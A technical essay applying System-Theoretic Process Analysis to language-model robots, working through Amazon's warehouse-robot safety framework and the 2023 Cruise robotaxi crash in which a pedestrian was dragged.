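# System-theoretic hazard analysis of robots that combine language-model planners with skill policies

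## How STPA works and how a language-model robot is layered

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method for working out how a machine could injure people or cause some other loss, ideally before anyone builds it. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed it for complex systems with a lot of software, and her colleague John Thomas has written much of the guidance on using it. STPA treats safety as a control problem. A controller gives a command, something carries it out, and information about the result returns to the controller. Accidents happen when this loop allows a dangerous state to arise.

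A robot that works from spoken or written instructions contains several of these loops, one on top of another. A language model turns an instruction such as "wash the cup" into steps. Separately trained programs called skills carry out the steps, and motors move the arm. The language model has only the information that the cameras and lower layers send it. If that information doesn't show that the cup has slipped, the robot goes on to the next step as though it were still holding the cup.

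### Accidents in which nothing breaks

STPA is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), Leveson's model of what causes accidents. STAMP's central claim is that an accident can happen even when every component works as designed, because the components can interact in dangerous ways.

The usual example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe that crashed in 1999. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes how the legs unfolded during the descent, as planned. Sensors in the footpads picked up the vibration, which was within the design specification, and sent a brief signal to the computer, as required. The computer treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the descent engines, as specified. The lander fell and hit the surface at about 80 kilometres an hour. Leveson and Thomas (2018) add in their STPA handbook that the engineers had started this software early to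 even out the processor's load. Perhaps for that reason, nobody had written a requirement about false signals from the legs.

Older methods analyze accidents in terms of component failures. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) divides the system into components, asks how each could fail and what would follow, and combines the results. Fault tree analysis starts from the accident and traces it back, through AND and OR branches, to the failures that could produce it. Both methods suit accidents like the bursting of a steel tank, where moisture gets in, the metal corrodes, the pressure bursts the tank, and fragments fly out. An engineer can estimate a probability for each step and add a barrier against it. Leveson and Thomas argue that this works only if the components operate independently, behave the same alone as they do together, and have no feedback loops between them. The failures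 must also be random enough for an engineer to assign them a probability, and software errors are not. On the lander, an assessor might have noted that all three touchdown sensors had to agree and put the chance of a triple failure at one in a billion. That estimate would leave out the possibility that the unfolding legs could shake all the sensors at once without any component failing.

This description of the older methods comes from the people who built the newer one, and comparative trials have to settle whether STPA finds more in practice. STAMP still includes component failure, treating a chain of failures as one of several kinds of inadequate control. Engineers have since applied the argument to robots. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) gives unsafe interactions between working components as the reason to use STPA in a clinic.

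### The four steps

**Losses and hazards.** The system's stakeholders first name the losses, which are outcomes they will not accept. For a car, Thomas lists loss of life or serious injury (L-1) and damage to the vehicle or to objects outside it (L-2), and a company may add lost customers or a failed mission. The analyst then names the hazards, which are system states that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of surrounding conditions. One hazard for the car might be failing to keep a safe distance from obstacles.

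Under this definition, "brake failure" is a possible cause of a hazard rather than a hazard itself, so analysts consider it later. Wind that carries a radioactive release towards a city is also excluded because the designers can't control it, but the release itself is a hazard. "Aircraft in flight" doesn't count either, because although it can precede a crash, the system has to allow it. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards and then rewriting each one as a constraint, such as "the vehicle must keep a safe distance from obstacles".

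**Control structure.** Next the analyst draws the controllers and what they control. Commands, which STPA calls control actions, run downwards and feedback runs upwards, so controllers with more authority sit higher on the page. A controller can itself be controlled. For example, an aircraft's autopilot controls the elevators and ailerons, and the flight crew controls the autopilot. The diagram shows functions and need not match the wiring. A downward arrow shows that a command can be sent, without assuming that the receiver obeys it.

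Each controller contains a control algorithm, which selects commands, and a process model, which holds what the controller takes to be the state of the thing it controls. Thomas calls the contents of a process model beliefs, even when the controller is a few lines of code. The lander's process model showed the craft as on the ground while it was still in the air. Controllers use feedback to keep their process models accurate, and people need it as much as software does. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator whose brake pedals kept breaking, although identical pedals lasted well in the real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator did not reproduce the dip, so pilots kept pressing, longer and harder than they needed to. The better repair was to program the dip into the simulator, because stronger pedals would not have given pilots the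 missing feedback.

The handbook has a procedure for finding such gaps from the drawing. For example, an aircraft's brake control unit has to pulse the brakes in a skid, so its process model must include whether the aircraft is skidding. To keep that entry up to date, the unit needs a measurement that reveals a skid, such as wheel speed. If no arrow in the drawing carries wheel speed to the unit, the analyst has found a missing feedback channel before considering any dangerous commands.

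**Unsafe control actions.** In the third step, the analyst asks when each command would lead to a hazard and lists these cases as unsafe control actions (UCAs). Each UCA has a fixed form, as in this model entry from Thomas (2024), *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*: "Computer provides Shift-to-Park cmd while vehicle is moving [H-1]". The computer is the source, "provides" is the type, Shift-to-Park is the control action, "while vehicle is moving" is the context, and "[H-1]" refers to a hazard listed in step one.

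There are four types. For the command to shift into Park, they could look like this:

1. *The controller does not provide the command.* The computer does not shift to Park when the driver gets out on a slope.
2. *The controller provides it.* The computer shifts to Park while the vehicle is moving.
3. *The command comes too early, too late or out of order.* The computer shifts to Park several seconds after the driver has got out, when the car is already rolling.
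4. *The command stops too soon or lasts too long.* This type does not apply to a single, momentary command such as Shift-to-Park. It does apply to braking, which a computer might release before the car has slowed.

The context is the most important part of a UCA, since designers would never include a command that was dangerous in every context. It has to describe the true state of the world. "Computer shifts to Park when it wrongly registers the car as stationary" is a badly written UCA because it includes a cause, which belongs in step four. The analyst also writes down UCAs that some safeguard is supposed to catch, because STPA is a worst-case method and assigns no probabilities. The analyst can invert each UCA to get a requirement on the controller, such as "the computer must not shift to Park while the vehicle is moving."

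Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete, but this completeness covers only the ways a command can be wrong. Analysts still have to think of the contexts themselves, and an analyst who never thinks of the slope will leave it out.

The last step of STPA is to identify **loss scenarios**. The handbook divides them into those that explain why the controller would give the unsafe command and those that explain why a safe command might not be executed, or might be executed badly. A scenario has to be a connected story. "Wheel speed sensor fails" is only a factor, and listing such factors turns the exercise back into an FMEA.

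### Sorting causes by their place in the loop

Step four was long the least structured part of the method. Thomas (2012) complained in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* that people applied STPA ad hoc because it had no formal structure. Step three was later given a fixed sentence form, and users asked for something similar in step four. In response, Thomas sorted scenarios into four classes according to where the problem enters the control loop. The table gives his name for each class, the pattern it follows when the UCA is a command that the controller *provides*, and his application to the lander.

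| Class | Pattern | Mars Polar Lander |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe Controller Behavior | An input correctly indicates the context, and the controller gives the command anyway | The touchdown input correctly indicates that the lander is in the air; the controller disables the thrusters |
| 2. Unsafe Feedback/Information | The context is true, and the feedback does not adequately indicate it | The lander is in the air; the touchdown feedback does not indicate this |
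| 3. Unsafe Control Execution | The controller does not give the command, and the process receives it anyway | The controller sends no disable command; the lander receives one |
| 4. Unsafe Process Behavior | The process does not receive the command, and behaves as if it had | The thrusters receive no disable command and are disabled all the same |

The names vary a little. *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024), a companion set of slides, uses "Inadequate" where the table has "Unsafe". The summary charts in both sets call the second and third classes "Unsafe Feedback Path" and "Unsafe Control Path", which are perhaps the easiest names to remember.

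Sorting the causes is useful because different causes call for different repairs. Suppose the car shifts into Park at speed. The speed reading may have been right, but the software followed a rule that an open door always means Park (class 1). The wheels may have locked on ice, so that an accurate wheel sensor reported zero speed while the car slid (class 2). Another control unit may have sent the command, or an old command may have been delayed in a buffer (class 3). Or the transmission may have shifted into Park mechanically without a command (class 4). Better speed sensing would help only with the class 2 cause.

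Within each class, the analyst looks for causes that involve a failure and for causes that do not. The second search is unusual, and Thomas demonstrates it on class 2 for the lander. If the sensor worked as specified and its output was "touchdown", its input must have been vibration above some threshold. The engineers then look for anything that could shake the footpads that hard while the craft is still in the air, such as leg deployment or the jolt of the parachute. Possible remedies include ignoring touchdown signals until late in the descent, filtering out brief ones, or checking them against the radar altimeter.

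When the UCA is a command that the controller does *not* provide, classes 3 and 4 instead cover cases where the controller does provide the command but it is not received or not carried out. *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026) works through a case from Google in which an on-call engineer does not roll back a software release that is harming customers. In class 1, the engineer sees the errors but does not believe the release is causing them, perhaps because no customer has complained. In class 2, the monitoring is down or covers the wrong servers. In class 3, the engineer orders the rollback, but a freeze on changes blocks it. In class 4, the order arrives but the service does not roll back, for instance because the rollback needs a version of the database that no longer exists.

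The classes can overlap. Class 1 requires only that *one* input be correct, so a second, misleading input may still determine the decision. In that case, Thomas has the analyst stop at the edge of the controller, record which input would have that effect, and look for its causes under class 2. He concedes that the scheme has more rules and takes longer to teach. He also reports that every application so far has found scenarios that earlier work had missed, though most of the applications he lists came from MIT or had him as a co-author.

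### The layers of the robot

A control structure for a language-model robot has roughly five levels. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned robot control, describes this structure more generally as a cycle: a task sets a goal, models select actions, controllers compute commands, actuators move the body, and new observations inform the next decision.

| Level | What it sends down | What it needs to learn from below |
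|---|---|---|
| Person | An instruction: "wash the cup" | Whether the task is finished, stuck or dangerous |
| Planner (a language or vision-language model) | The next step: "pick up the cup" | Whether the last step worked, and what has changed |
| Skill (a trained policy or a program) | Short movements of the hand and gripper | Where the cup is, and whether the grip holds |
| Motion controller | Commands to the motors | Joint positions, speeds and forces |
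| Body and surroundings | Physical effects on objects and people | (nothing lies below) |

The right-hand column lists what each level would need, but actual robots often supply less. Gao and colleagues use the example of a gripper that closes without securing the cup. The joint sensors correctly report that the gripper is closed, but this by itself does not confirm a secure grasp. If the planner's process model then shows the cup as held, the error is the same as the lander's, a false conclusion drawn from working sensors.

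The levels also run at very different speeds. The person acts least often, sometimes once per task. In *ω-0* (2026), a policy for humanoid robots, the software encodes the instruction at the start of an episode and reuses it until the end, so a correction given partway through would have to reach the policy by another route. The planner acts more often. *Long-Horizon Manipulation via Trace-Conditioned VLA Planning* (2026) reports a planner that runs at about 2 hertz (twice a second) on a real robot, above a skill layer at about 10 hertz. In the same paper, the system calls the planner once every 100 steps of the skill layer. At 10 hertz that would be once every ten seconds, so the 2 hertz may describe how fast the planner can run rather than how often it is called. How often it is called matters more for safety. The speeds are closer in *NebulaVLA* (2026), where the upper level runs at about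 10 hertz and the lower at about 20, although the upper level there passes down abstract guidance for movement rather than a named step.

Many skills are now vision-language-action models (VLAs), which map camera images and an instruction to robot movements. They usually produce movements in batches called chunks. *ω-0* predicts 25 actions at a time, executes the first 8, and then takes a new picture. Each prediction takes about 0.14 seconds.

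A robot need not stand still while it computes the next chunk. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) gives the resulting delay, counted in control steps, as

d = ⌈(T_VL + K × T_step) / Δt⌉

Here T_VL is the time for one pass through the vision-language part of the model, T_step is the time for one pass through the part that generates actions, K is the number of those action-generating passes (ten by default), and Δt is the length of a control step, 50 milliseconds. The brackets mean rounding up. If a prediction took 140 milliseconds, the new chunk would arrive three steps late, and the robot would move during those steps based on an older image. The lower-level motion controller has to keep up with every action as it arrives, and it normally runs much faster because it also corrects the joints between actions.

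In STPA, such a delay is late feedback, a class 2 cause, and it can easily produce a UCA of the third type, a sound command given at the wrong time. Gao and colleagues also note, without using STPA's terms, that a well-chosen target can be out of date before the arm reaches it, and that someone has to decide when a new observation should replace the queued actions.

Because the loops are stacked, the same cause can correctly belong to two of Thomas's classes. A skill is the controlled process in the planner's loop and the controller in its own loop with the motors. Suppose the planner sends "stop" and the arm keeps moving. If the message never reached the skill, the cause is in class 3. If the message arrived and the skill kept moving the arm, the cause is in class 4 for the planner's loop, but in class 1 for the skill's own loop, because a controller had a correct input and still gave the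 wrong command. The class 4 label directs attention to what the planner could do about a skill that does not respond, such as cutting the power, and the class 1 label to how engineers trained the skill. Anyone comparing cases therefore has to state which loop a label refers to.

### Two layers in one network

The planner and skill discussed so far are separate programs, with a sentence such as "pick up the cup" passing between them, but they don't have to be separate. *A Survey on Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a family of robot models that divide the work between a slow "System 2", which reasons, and a fast "System 1", which acts. Some of these models share parameters between the two systems.

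*Leap-VLA* (2026) goes further and splits a single model into a slow loop and a fast loop. In designs that join two separate models, the fast model receives only language or a fixed summary from the slow one. In *Leap-VLA*, the fast loop uses, layer by layer, everything the slow loop has computed and stored. These stored results age between updates, so the fast loop also receives a measurement of their age and is trained to allow for it. *UniFS* (2026) updates different depths of one network at different rates, with no sharp border between slow and fast. It reuses the stored results of the slower parts until their next update.

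*Hierarchical Reasoning Action Head for Tiny Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses "planning" in a different sense from the five-level picture. Its model keeps a high-level "planning state" and a low-level "action state" and refines the two together before it outputs a chunk of movements. The planning state holds visual context that guides the movement, whereas the planner in the five-level picture chooses between actions such as picking up the cup and turning on the tap.

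STPA can represent such a network as two controllers, because its diagrams show functions rather than hardware. Step three is harder, because a UCA needs a control action that an analyst can name. People can write, log and test "planner orders *pick up the cup* while a hand is in the way". When the upper layer passes down several thousand numbers, the command is still there in some sense, but nobody can read it or easily place a check between the layers. The analyst can always merge the two into one controller, since Leveson and Thomas require only one controller, one control action and one controlled process to begin. The merged diagram is accurate, but it no longer shows the feedback between planner and skill, so the analyst can't use it to identify where that feedback could be missing.

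## Amazon's analysis of a warehouse robot

*Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) applies all four steps of STPA to a warehouse robot built from separate programs, in which each command between programs has a name. Gianpiero Negri, who heads the Robotics Safety Center of Excellence at Amazon Robotics, presented the work at MIT's STAMP workshop in March 2026 as a framework still in development.

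The robot carries shelving units or single items between storage and picking stations, day and night, in aisles where people also work. It normally drives at 1.5 to 2 metres a second. Its lidar, a laser scanner, measures distances all round the robot 30 times a second, out to about 25 metres. A depth camera faces forward, and a neural network combines the data from both sensors.

Negri uses STPA because established machine-safety standards assume that designers can fully specify a machine's behavior, list its possible faults and validate it once, and none of these assumptions holds for a trained perception network.

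### Hazards and the baseline design

The losses are a worker's injury or death (L-1), damage to the warehouse or its equipment (L-2), and a failed mission or downtime (L-3). Negri names three hazards and turns each into a constraint on the whole system.

| Hazard | Losses | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| H-1: the robot touches a worker or is in close proximity to one | L-1 | Stay further than the braking distance from any person at all times |
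| H-2: the robot moves at speed near people | L-1 | At most 1.0 m/s within 2 m of a person, and 0.5 m/s within 1 m |
| H-3: the robot is in a restricted zone, or cannot move | L-1, L-2, L-3 | Stay out of restricted zones, and always be able to move in normal operation |

H-1 is loosely worded. People and robots share these aisles, so the system has to let them get close to each other, and the speed limits allow this. The braking-distance constraint better states what must not happen. Preventing H-3 also conflicts with preventing the other two hazards, since a robot that stopped at every uncertain reading would protect people but bring the warehouse to a standstill.

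The baseline design has three levels. A human operator at the top sends missions, settings and operating limits, and receives periodic logs. The navigation controller in the middle has four parts. Perception estimates the robot's position and surroundings, the path planner chooses a trajectory, the motion controller commands the wheels, and a simple proximity safety check outputs either normal running or emergency stop. The robot itself is the bottom level.

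Negri specifies before the analysis that this baseline cannot recognize unfamiliar inputs, monitor drift, slow the robot in proportion to risk, show the operator how well perception is working, or guarantee that safety commands arrive. STPA's contribution was to connect these already specified gaps to particular commands that could hurt somebody, which gives an engineer a way to judge whether a repair is good enough.

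### A person hidden by another robot

In UCA-1, the first of nine unsafe control actions that Negri lists, the motion controller does not give the stop command although a person is within braking distance. This leads to hazard H-1 and so to loss L-1. In one scenario, which involves no fault, a second robot drives past and blocks the lidar for 67 milliseconds, and a person steps into the hidden area. The perception system reports a clear aisle, so the motion controller keeps the robot moving. This is a class 2 cause in Thomas's scheme because the feedback does not show the true state.

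At 30 scans a second, 67 milliseconds is two scans. A robot moving at 2 metres a second covers 13.4 centimetres in that time. Whether that matters depends on the full stopping distance, which Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, writes for a warehouse robot as

d_stop = v × τ + v² / (2a) + d_margin

Here v is the speed, τ the delay between sensing and control, a the braking deceleration, and d_margin a reserve. Or's example is a robot moving at 1.2 metres a second, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, a braking deceleration of 1.6 metres per second squared and a reserve of 0.2 metres. It needs 0.95 metres to stop. If a blocked view leaves only 0.8 metres of floor that the robot can rely on, the safety software should refuse or change the movement.

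Negri gives no braking figure. By Or's figure, a robot moving at 2 metres a second needs 1.25 metres for braking alone, and the blind spot adds about a tenth to that distance. The robot could therefore hit someone it would otherwise have stopped just short of, but not someone farther away.

Apart from a general requirement on reporting, Negri assigns four safety requirements (SRs) to UCA-1. SR-1 requires a stop command within 100 milliseconds of detecting a person in 95% of cases, and within 150 milliseconds in all cases. This limit does not cover the delay in detection caused by the blocked lidar. SR-4 requires the robot to keep detecting people when one type of sensor fails, but this lidar has not failed, and the forward-facing camera could miss someone coming from the side. SR-6 concerns the delivery of safety commands, and the controller has issued none in this scenario. The remaining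 requirement, SR-2, is that perception detect at least 98% of hazards over 50,000 test scenarios. It helps only if the test set contains enough passing robots, and even then it allows up to 1,000 misses.

Negri documents a complete chain from loss to requirement, but no requirement addresses a hidden person. Or's rule would supply one. It subtracts the uncertainty from the measured clearance and intervenes when the remainder is shorter than the stopping distance. The robot would then have to slow down as if someone might be standing behind the other machine. In a zone that may hold 40 robots, this would happen constantly and cause the downtime in L-3.

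### A stop command that arrives late

UCA-2 is a stop command that comes too late. In one scenario that could lead to this, a system designed for 20 robots runs with 50, and the delay before it responds rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds. In another, 15 people and 8 robots are in the same scene, and the delays add up to 116 milliseconds even though every component meets its specification. Multiplying each delay by 2 metres a second gives the distances below.

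| Delay | Where it appears | Distance before the robot responds | Extra distance compared with 22 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 ms | Before the fleet grows | 4.4 cm | – |
| 100 ms | SR-1 limit for 95% of cases | 20.0 cm | 15.6 cm |
| 116 ms | Crowded scene | 23.2 cm | 18.8 cm |
| 150 ms | UCA-2, and the absolute limit in SR-1 | 30.0 cm | 25.6 cm |
| 180 ms | After the fleet grows | 36.0 cm | 31.6 cm |

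With Or's braking figure, the growth of the fleet lengthens the whole stop by about a quarter. The delay adds much less distance at low speed. At 0.5 metres a second, the robot travels 9 centimetres during a delay of 180 milliseconds and another 8 while braking.

The table also shows a conflict, since a delay of 150 milliseconds is unsafe under UCA-2 but permitted under SR-1. Part of the problem is that SR-1 is ambiguous. If its clock starts when a person comes into the sensors' view, a delay of 180 milliseconds violates it. If the clock starts only when perception reports the person, SR-1 does not cover slow perception, and no other requirement limits it. Negri probably means the latter, because in the presentation the baseline meets SR-1 through dedicated real-time hardware for the motion controller. In that case, SR-1 does not cover the delay that produced the scenario.

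The fleet numbers are also inconsistent. The stated operating limit is 40 robots per zone, but the scenario uses the phrase "designed for 20", and the overload occurs at 50. Perhaps the 20 refers to the network or the processor rather than to the zone. Negri doesn't explain why more robots should slow down a machine that does its safety computing on board. The cause matters because a crowded radio channel and an overloaded processor need different fixes.

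Whatever the cause, an obvious safeguard is a controller that keeps surplus robots out of the zone. Negri's diagram has no such controller, and Negri lists integration with fleet management as future work. In *Applying STPA on Mixed Fleet Factory Scenarios*, Berger, Buysse and colleagues (2025) analyzed collisions among mobile robots, people and factory equipment in three scenarios. They concluded that the fleet controller's choice of routes and its operating rules could significantly improve safety beyond what the design of each robot achieves.

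### The Runtime Safety Supervisor

Negri's remedy is to add a controller, the Runtime Safety Supervisor, between the operator and the navigation controller. Its Monitor watches the sensors and the perception software. Its State Predictor runs a virtual model to estimate risks a little ahead of time. Its Decision Engine can change the robot's operating mode, reduce its speed or trigger an emergency stop.

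The Monitor's first task is to recognize unfamiliar inputs. In one of Negri's scenarios, staff wear yellow vests that do not match the training data, and perception can be wrong about them with high confidence. The baseline passes that result on without marking it as doubtful. The Monitor adds a warning, and SR-3 then requires the robot to slow to 0.5 metres a second within 2 seconds. This limit is generous, since slowing at Or's braking rate takes just under a second. A robot that used the full 2 seconds would travel about 3.3 metres before reaching the required speed, so it might not slow in time for a worker two metres ahead. Negri proposes to test SR-3 by deliberately introducing faults, which covers only the kinds of unfamiliarity that engineers think to introduce.

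Drift is slower. Negri describes a change of lighting from 4,000 to 5,500 kelvin, a bluer white, that lowers perception's accuracy from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months without any alarm. SR-8 requires the Monitor to track performance continuously, and a decline of more than 5% must lead to an investigation within 24 hours. If the decline were steady and the 5% meant percentage points, the alarm would come after about ten weeks, when the error rate had already risen from 1.8% to 6.8%. A tighter threshold would fix this delay, but measuring accuracy in a working warehouse is a harder problem. A robot that fails to detect a person has no record of the miss, so the Monitor needs an independent record of who was in the aisle. This could come from fixed cameras or human reviewers, for instance, but Negri does not name a source.

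The requirement for **acknowledgement of safety commands** comes from a scenario in which radio interference destroys an emergency stop command before it reaches the robot. The baseline uses UDP, a network protocol that does not confirm delivery, and the watchdog, a timer that should detect a loss of contact, does not trip. This is a class 3 cause, since someone gave the right command and the robot never received it. SR-6 requires the receiver to acknowledge each safety command within 10 milliseconds. If no acknowledgement arrives in that time, the sender repeats the command up to three times. Every command must arrive within 50 milliseconds.

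Four attempts at 10-millisecond intervals fit into that limit, during which the robot moves at most 10 centimetres. But interference that lasts longer can destroy all four. The sender then detects that the command has not been acknowledged, which is an improvement on the baseline, but the robot is still moving. At that point only an onboard mechanism can stop it, such as a watchdog that halts the robot when contact is lost, and none of the eight requirements mentions the watchdog.

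The operator now has a manual override and gets live figures for detection coverage, response latency and fallback effectiveness instead of periodic logs. But none of the nine unsafe control actions (UCAs) is an action by the operator, so the analysis doesn't establish which figure should prompt which command, or how quickly. An investigation within 24 hours is useful for maintenance, but it cannot protect someone a robot is already approaching.

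Finally, graduated response replaces the choice between normal running and emergency stop. It gives the Decision Engine a milder response to weak evidence, which should reduce needless stops such as UCA-3, where the robot stays halted because perception has misclassified an object. Negri derives it mainly from SR-3, which addresses UCA-5, where the robot fails to slow down within 2 metres of a person because its software has no speed rule based on proximity. However, SR-3 takes effect only on unfamiliar input, drift or degradation. When perception works normally and correctly reports a person 1.5 metres away, no requirement makes the motion controller slow down. Inverting UCA-5 in the usual way would have directly produced a requirement to slow down near people, and the system-level speed limits already contain the numbers for it.

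### How far the evidence goes

Negri concludes that the new design satisfies all eight requirements, but this is a judgment about a design on paper. Some of it also conflicts with the scenarios. According to the presentation, the baseline meets SR-2's 98% detection target through extensive training, but accuracy falls to 91.7% in the lighting scenario.

Other small errors matter because Negri claims traceability, the ability to follow each requirement back to a loss, as a benefit. The list of UCAs links late or wrong output from perception to contact with a person (H-1), while the traceability matrix lists the same UCAs under restricted zones and immobility (H-3). The lost emergency stop appears as a cause of a missing *reroute* command. The analysis gives the Decision Engine three graduated responses in one place and four in another. An author could correct all of these quickly, but a safety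 engineer who used the matrix to decide what to retest after a software change could miss a test relevant to injuries.

A larger omission is that Negri lists no UCAs for the Supervisor, which is also a controller and therefore subject to step three. The Supervisor could order a stop in the path of another robot, or let a robot speed up because its virtual model is out of date. SR-5 allows for such errors by requiring that at least 95% of safety interventions work and that fewer than 2% create a new hazard, but these targets do not identify which interventions are dangerous.

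At the time of the talk, the STPA, the architecture and the simulations were still in progress. Negri planned a simulation with more than 10,000 scenarios, a 30-day pilot with 10 robots, and then a six-month field trial with 120, but had yet to schedule either trial with real robots. The presentation refers to "preliminary testing" that addresses all eight criteria, but it contains no measured results. Its closing summary lists the targets as ones the simulation and the pilot "shall" meet.

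The trials could show whether commands arrive in 50 milliseconds and whether latency stays acceptable in a busy zone, but they could show much less about injuries. If all 120 robots ran around the clock for six months, they would accumulate about 526,000 robot-hours. If no serious injury occurred in that time, dividing three by the hours observed, the usual statistical rule, would put the rate below one per 175,000 robot-hours with 95% confidence. Negri's stated concern is fleets of more than a million robots. At that upper limit, a million robots running continuously would average one serious injury about every eleven minutes.

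Negri's assessment of the design against safety standards is also provisional. It includes TS 22440, a specification for the functional safety of AI systems, which Negri lists as expected in 2026. According to ISO/IEC, the part with worked examples was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April.

Amazon does not appear to have published results from either trial. In June 2026 it announced a new version of Proteus, a mobile robot that moves carts weighing up to nearly 400 kilograms. Workers will give the new version its tasks in ordinary language, and it will work out the priority, route and timing. Amazon was piloting it in its laboratories and planned to deploy it in Europe in the first half of 2027. The announcement did not mention the Supervisor, and Negri does not say whether Proteus is the robot in the analysis. In Negri's diagram, the operator sends missions to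 the navigation controller. A robot that interprets spoken requests needs another controller on that path, with its own process model and UCAs.

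## Robotaxis: the 2023 Cruise crash and fleets at failed traffic signals

Negri worked out in advance how a robot could hurt someone while all its parts were working. A driverless car owned by Cruise, a robotaxi company that belonged mostly to General Motors (GM), hurt someone this way in San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023. Another car threw a pedestrian into the Cruise car's lane. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 metres while trying to pull over.

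Cruise (2024) released two reports that it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent investigated the technical causes of the crash. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, but it relied on data from Cruise, and large parts of its report are blacked out. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Philip Koopman (2024) combined the timelines from both reports and drew the safety lessons that neither firm had been asked to draw. He advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favorably as possible.

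Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST) is STAMP's method for analysing accidents that have already happened. The analyst draws the control structure that should have prevented the loss, then asks what each controller, from the machine up to the regulator, did and what information it had. Nobody appears to have published a CAST analysis or an STPA of this crash. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) comes closest. It applies 159 audit questions for AI systems to the public record and could assess only 51 of them. The unsafe control action and the classes of cause below are therefore this report's own interpretation of the investigators' findings, and neither Exponent nor Koopman uses those terms.

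### The crash, second by second

The Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side when their light turned green. A woman was crossing the far side of the intersection against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her. By then the Cruise car had been tracking her for more than half a minute, and the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But the software compared those paths only with the Cruise car's planned route, so a likely collision between two other road users did not change the car's plan.

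The Nissan hit the pedestrian at 35 kilometres an hour, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. It carried her on its hood and roof for 1.7 seconds, and then she fell into the Cruise car's lane, about 6.5 metres from where that car would hit her. By then the Cruise car was tracking her only intermittently. It sent a braking command only 0.25 seconds before contact, in response to an obstacle it had not identified, and hit her at 30 kilometres an hour.

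Exponent's own calculation suggests that the car could have avoided her if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision, although Exponent concluded that it might not have been able to. Allowing for the lag in the brakes, a braking command 0.78 seconds before contact would have prevented the impact. She landed at that moment, so if the car had waited until then, it would have had to respond instantly. If it had begun braking when the Nissan struck her, it would have had about two seconds to spare.

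The Cruise car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with the woman underneath. About a twentieth of a second later it started moving again. It reached 12 kilometres an hour before stopping 8.8 seconds after the impact.

### Why the car pulled over

Cruise had designed the second movement to reduce risk. After a collision or a malfunction, its cars were supposed to reach a *minimal risk condition*, preferably out of the way of traffic. Koopman points out that the name is misleading. The industry definition requires only a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash, even if other options carry less risk.

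In STPA's form, the unsafe control action is "Driving software provides the pull-over command while a person is under the car". The same command could be sensible after a light scrape with another vehicle. In the Cruise crash, two entries in the software's process model were wrong about the context.

The first was the place of impact. Cruise's collision-detection software chose a response according to the type of object, the place of impact and the likely severity. It treated everything that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person, so the failure to identify the woman didn't affect the response at this stage. A frontal collision would have led to an emergency stop, but the software registered a side collision, which led to a milder response, a stop in the outermost lane. It had inferred the place of impact from the last tracking data before contact. At that range the lidar could detect little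 of the woman except one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane.

The second wrong entry came from the map. The car was already in the outermost lane, so even the milder response required no further movement. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software registered the car as not yet in an acceptable place. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was despite the mistake about the side collision.

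Exponent could trace both errors because Cruise's software had separate parts for perception, prediction and planning. A driving system trained as one network might have no records of these steps to inspect.

### Signals from under the car

The car had no reliable indication of what was underneath it because its body blocked the lidar's view there. But the software did receive other signals.

| Seconds after impact | Signal | Effect on the car |
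|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | The front wheel runs over the woman and sets off the anti-lock brakes | The choice of a pull-over stands |
| 0 to 8.8 | A side camera shows her feet and lower legs | The software briefly detects the legs but neither classifies nor tracks them |
| 3.8 | Her body resists the car's motion, and traction control activates | The car keeps trying to pull over |
| 5.8 | One rear wheel has turned by a different amount from the others | The software registers a degraded state and begins to stop |

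The last signal ended the dragging only by accident, because the software treated the mismatch between the wheels as a malfunction of the car, and its rules for that malfunction required a stop. Otherwise the car could have continued for up to 30 metres while looking for a place to pull over. Stopping took another three seconds. Koopman notes that Exponent calls the stop "immediate", although the procedure for that malfunction was to slow down gradually.

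Which of Thomas's classes these causes belong to depends on how much of the software the analyst treats as the controller. If the controller is only the collision-detection software, the cause is in class 2, because the tracking data it received put the woman at the side of the car. If the controller is the whole driving software, the cause is in class 1, because the camera images were a correct input and the car moved anyway. An engineer who put the cause in class 2 would look for a better contact sensor or a view under the car, while one who put it in class 1 would ask why the software commanded the car to move when the images showed a pair of legs beside a wheel seconds after a collision.

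A simpler safeguard, needing neither, would have been a process model that kept the pedestrian's last known position and marked it as uncertain. The software lost track of her after the Nissan struck her a few metres away, so she could not have gone far. Yet the car then behaved as though nobody was there, which Koopman compares to forgetting. Keeping her last position would have given the software a reason to stay still. Exponent concedes that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

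### Remote staff and the levels above them

Cruise also had contractors at a remote assistance centre in Arizona who could have told the car to stay where it was. They could see and hear the scene through the car's cameras and microphones. They connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car had started moving again after 1.83 seconds. Remote assistance sends feedback up to a person and advice or commands back down to the car, and here the software moved the car before either could make a difference.

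Koopman argues that the car should have needed the staff's approval before moving, and that a short wait would have been justified despite the pressure to keep roads clear. That pressure may have shaped the design, since earlier Cruise cars had stalled and blocked streets in well-publicized incidents. A connection to the remote staff would not have been enough by itself. *CEDAR-42001* raises the question of whether they had the time and authority to intervene, and an interlock to lock the car in place.

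What the staff saw remains uncertain. According to notes a Cruise employee took within ten days of the crash, one operator saw the woman land on the hood and heard the bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either operator.

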